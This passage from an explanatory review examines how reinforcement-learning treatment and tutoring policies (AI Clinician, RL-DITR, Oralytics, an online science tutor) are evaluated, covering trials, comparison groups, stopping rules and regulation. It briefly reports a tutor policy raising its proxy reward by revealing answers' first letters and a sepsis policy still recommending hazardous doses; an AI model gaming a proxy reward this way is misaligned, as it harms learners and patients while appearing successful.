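| The highest fluid dose when blood pressure is not low and the patient already has too much fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

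Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. The team then deducted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision and retrained the policy, which reduced its count to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians' figure.

Counting recommendations avoids the need to estimate what would have happened to the patients. But the team tested the retrained policy against the same four definitions it had used for the penalties. The policy also still recommended most of the hazardous actions, whereas a separate rule would have blocked them all.

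The definitions of hazardous decisions are also uncertain. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that this may have been deliberate. The records do not include the clinicians' reasons, so some decisions counted as hazardous may have been sound.

The team also concluded that the penalties had reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues caution that these values depend directly on the reward, and that harsher scoring was bound to lower them. The values are also doubtful if the scale still ran from −100 to +100, because 99.5 would then mean that almost every patient survived, and 0 would mean that about half died. In the AI Clinician's earlier records, 22.5% died.

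### Giving the advice to a doctor

Once doctors see the advice, the hospital is testing the doctors and the policy together. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 written sepsis cases. Each case came with no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

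The AI Clinician's advice shifted the average fluid prescription by 90 millilitres per hour from what doctors prescribed without advice. The shift was 85 when the advice came with an explanation. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted the average by 70, which was not statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice any more closely than the rest, so a hospital should record what doctors prescribe rather than rely on what they say about the system.

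Recommending a higher dose than usual also made prescriptions vary more from doctor to doctor, while recommending a lower dose made them vary less. A hospital therefore cannot assume that giving every doctor the same advice will make treatment more uniform.

Written cases have no outcomes, so the study could not show whether the changed doses would have helped. It also left out much of a doctor's normal work, such as watching how a patient responds to one dose before choosing the next.

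Doctors' reactions also affect how many patients a later trial needs. The estimate of 1,800 patients per group for the diuretic trial assumed that doctors would always follow the policy. If they accepted only half of the advice that differed from their own plans, the fall in mortality might be half as large, and the trial would need about 8,000 patients per group.

### First use without a comparison group

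The insulin policy RL-DITR went through several of these stages. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) fitted a patient model to the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They trained the policy to score well in that model while staying close to clinicians' doses. The model's glucose forecasts were wrong by about 40 mg/dL on average. The policy's doses differed from those chosen by an expert panel by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors.

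The team then used the policy to treat 16 patients. Their average daily glucose fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, and none had severe low glucose.

The dose comparison cannot be used to forecast this result, because it measures agreement with experts, not the expected fall in glucose. The trial also had no comparison group. Hospital staff normally adjust insulin when glucose is high, so the patients' readings would probably have improved under ordinary care too. Even if 17% of patients treated this way would have a severe episode, about one in 20 groups of 16 patients would have none. Wang and colleagues present the trial as a test of feasibility and call for larger studies.

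Oralytics, a phone program that encourages people to brush their teeth, depended more heavily on an assumed reward. Twice a day, a learning program decides whether to send a prompt, and a toothbrush with sensors then measures their brushing. The reward combines this measurement with an estimate of how a prompt affects later brushing, since people may start to ignore prompts that come too often. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the designers had 28 days of data from 32 people, none of whom had received any messages, so they had to assume how people would respond to the prompts.

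*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial, in which 79 dental patients used the program for 70 days each. The policy kept learning during the trial, so the team registered the learning method in advance. They also specified what the software should do when something failed. For example, if it could not build a new schedule of prompts, it would send each prompt with a probability of one half. These precautions were worthwhile, but an engineering error still spoiled the data of seven participants, and no simulation of brushing would have predicted that kind of problem.

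*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) reports that everyone in the trial received Oralytics. The program chose partly at random when to send prompts, so researchers can compare brushing after a prompt with brushing without one. But they cannot tell from this trial whether people brush better with Oralytics than without it, and 70 days is too short to show much about dental disease. Trella and colleagues planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

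### What a comparison group adds

A trial of a learned policy can mislead if it has no comparison group. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* compares three groups. One received messages chosen by a learned policy, one received messages chosen at random, and one received only requests to report their mood. Across all the groups, depression scores fell by 25% on average and anxiety scores by 24%. In a trial of the learned policy alone, falls of this size would have looked like a success, but the policy did no better overall than the alternatives.

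People with mild depression did improve more with the learned policy, but the researchers found this only when they looked at subgroups after the trial, so a new trial needs to confirm it. People who received only the mood requests replied to more of them than the other two groups did, which the researchers had not expected. If they had judged the program by its reply rate, the learned messages would have appeared harmful.

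Developers of phone programs have run many trials of learned policies, and Trella's team lists examples for exercise, weight loss, taking medicine, pain and smoking. Learned policies for hospital treatment have been used less in practice. The study of the AI Clinician's advice reported in 2023 that few AI decision-support systems were active in hospitals. A newer pilot, *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, concerns exercises after prostate surgery. Its reward measures whether patients complete their exercises and keep to a steady routine. The researchers analysed symptoms separately from the reward, so a patient's reward could rise without any less leakage.

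### A forecast beside its result

Education provides a rare case in which researchers published both an offline forecast and the result of a large randomised test. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an online science tutor. When a student gets a question wrong, the tutor offers help, such as a hint or a paragraph from the lesson, before the student tries again. The researchers first had the tutor choose the help at random, then used those records to learn which kind worked best for each question. They tested the learned policy against random help in more than 166,000 practice sessions. The table gives the biology figures, with random help first and the learned policy second.

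| | Offline forecast | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the second attempt | 55.1% → 66.4% | 58.5% → 68.3% |
| Estimated ability at the end of the session | 0.058 → 0.104 | 0.866 → 1.013 |
| Sessions with ten correct answers | 82.0% → 82.7% | 67.6% → 71.2% |

The forecast correctly predicted the direction of all three changes, and its predicted gain of 11.3 percentage points in second attempts was close to the 9.8 points in the live test. The other two gains were larger than predicted. However, the forecast counted every request for help separately, while the live figures are averages over sessions, so the sizes are only roughly comparable. This may also explain why the forecast for whole sessions was too low. It estimated the effect of choosing better help after one mistake while the rest of the session's help remained random, whereas the learned policy chose all the help in the live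 test.

The records were unusually good for off-policy evaluation, with three advantages that a hospital's records lack. The team knew the probability of every choice, the records included every available kind of help, and the policy treated each mistake as a separate decision.

The test is less informative about the reward. The system's designers wanted students to gain knowledge and stay engaged, but they could observe neither, so they set the reward to 0.4 times success on the second attempt plus 0.6 times the ability estimate, which depends on the student's first answers throughout the session. Success on the second attempt had almost no correlation (0.04) with success on the next question. For nearly a third of the fill-in-the-blank biology questions, the policy revealed the first letter of the answer, which makes the second attempt easier but may teach the student little.

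The ability estimate, which is a better sign of learning, also improved. Because the live test used the same measures as the forecast, Schmucker and colleagues confirmed that students did better during practice but did not show that they remembered more a month later.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) describes a smaller study that measured learning with a separate test. In it, 104 university students used a program that teaches probability. In two groups, students chose whether to solve each problem alone, study a worked solution or work with the tutor, but a learned policy could overrule them. One policy imitated earlier students, giving more weight to those who had learned most. The other was trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 2,716 students, with improvement between two tests as the reward. A third group received the three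 formats at random.

Students averaged 91% on the final test with the imitating policy, 84% with the reward-trained policy and 85% with random formats. The reward-trained policy overruled students in 67% of decisions and never assigned work with the tutor. Its reward was close to the real outcome, so its weak result may have come from poor predictions about the formats, or from chance.

The evidence for the imitating policy is also weak. When Islam compared all three groups at once, the differences in final scores were not statistically significant (p = 0.084). Some planned pairwise comparisons were significant, but Islam used one-sided tests on several measures. Excluding students with perfect scores on the first test reduced the random group to 16, so Islam added 11 students from the previous year. Students with the imitating policy also spent more time on the program than those with the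 reward-trained policy (1.52 hours against 1.11), which could account for some of the difference in their scores.

In the same dissertation, Islam tested these imitation methods offline by measuring how accurately they predicted successful students' choices in past records. This accuracy does not show how much new students would learn, so the offline tests provide no forecast to compare with the scores above.

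### What to decide before a randomised trial

A randomised trial can test the assumed reward as well as the policy if the team records both the reward score and the real outcome, and decides beforehand how it will interpret each result. In a trial of the insulin policy, the glucose formula would produce the score, and the real outcome might be infection, kidney injury or death within 30 days.

| | Patients do better | Patients do no better |
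|---|---|---|
| Score rises as predicted | Supports the reward and the simulator | Evidence against the reward |
| Score does not rise | The policy helps in a way that the score misses | Evidence against the simulator, but little evidence about the reward |

Without such a plan, the developers could change the outcome measure after seeing a disappointing result. If infections did not fall, they could report that glucose control had improved and call the trial a success.

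The team also has to state how large an effect it expects. Suppose the hospital predicts that the infection rate will fall from 10% to 7%. It would need about 1,350 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. If the rate then fell by only 0.2 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 2.5, which would rule out the predicted fall of 3 points. If the glucose score had also risen as expected, the hospital would have good reason to reject the link between its formula and infection. With only 100 patients in each group, the margin of error would be about 8 points, so the same result could not rule out the predicted fall.

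A trial needs stopping rules to protect patients and keep the analysis valid. If severe low glucose normally affects 1% of patients, five cases among the first 100 would occur by chance about once in 300 trials, so the hospital could agree to stop at that number. It also needs a rule for stopping early because of good results. A team that checks five times during a trial and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of declaring a useless policy effective. Trials with interim checks therefore require stronger evidence at each check.

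The comparison should keep every patient in their randomly assigned group, even when a doctor rejected the advice. Doctors may reject it mainly for the sickest patients, and leaving those patients out would bring back the confounding that randomisation removes. Doctors who have seen the advice may also start to treat other patients the same way. The hospital can avoid this by randomising whole wards instead of individual patients, though it will usually need more patients.

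### Records, reporting and regulation

The assumptions behind a policy can change between its design and its trial. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed *Reward Reports*, documents that developers update throughout a system's use. In a Reward Report, developers state what the system optimises and why, who can change it, how they will evaluate it and which failures they expect. They also log revisions. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller. For the insulin policy, a report could record who chose the slope below 140 mg/dL and which trial result would lead the hospital to change it, though it would not test the slope itself.

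DECIDE-AI, also from 2022, is a guideline for reporting the first small clinical studies of AI systems that advise on patient care. A large group of experts agreed on its 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it describe, among other things, the patients and users, how the system fitted into the clinic's work, how often users followed its advice, and any errors or harm. This information helps a hospital interpret a trial in which doctors ignored half the recommendations. The guideline covers only what to report, so a study can follow it completely and still have no comparison group or a poorly chosen outcome.

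In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued two draft guidance documents on AI. One, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), concerns drugs and biological products. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, it applies to AI that produces information for a regulatory decision about a product's safety, effectiveness or quality. It sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible enough for a particular purpose. Developers first define the question the model should answer and its role in answering it. They then assess the risk of relying on the model, plan and carry out suitable tests, and decide whether the results are good enough.

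This draft could cover a company that used simulated patients to support an application for a new insulin. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, an FDA official mentioned digital twins and adjustment for confounding among the ways companies use AI in drug development. She also said the agency would want to know about trial outcomes that AI had helped to measure. For a hospital program that recommends doses of an existing insulin, the other draft, on AI in device software, is more relevant if the program counts as a medical device.

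The drug guidance is not binding, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February.
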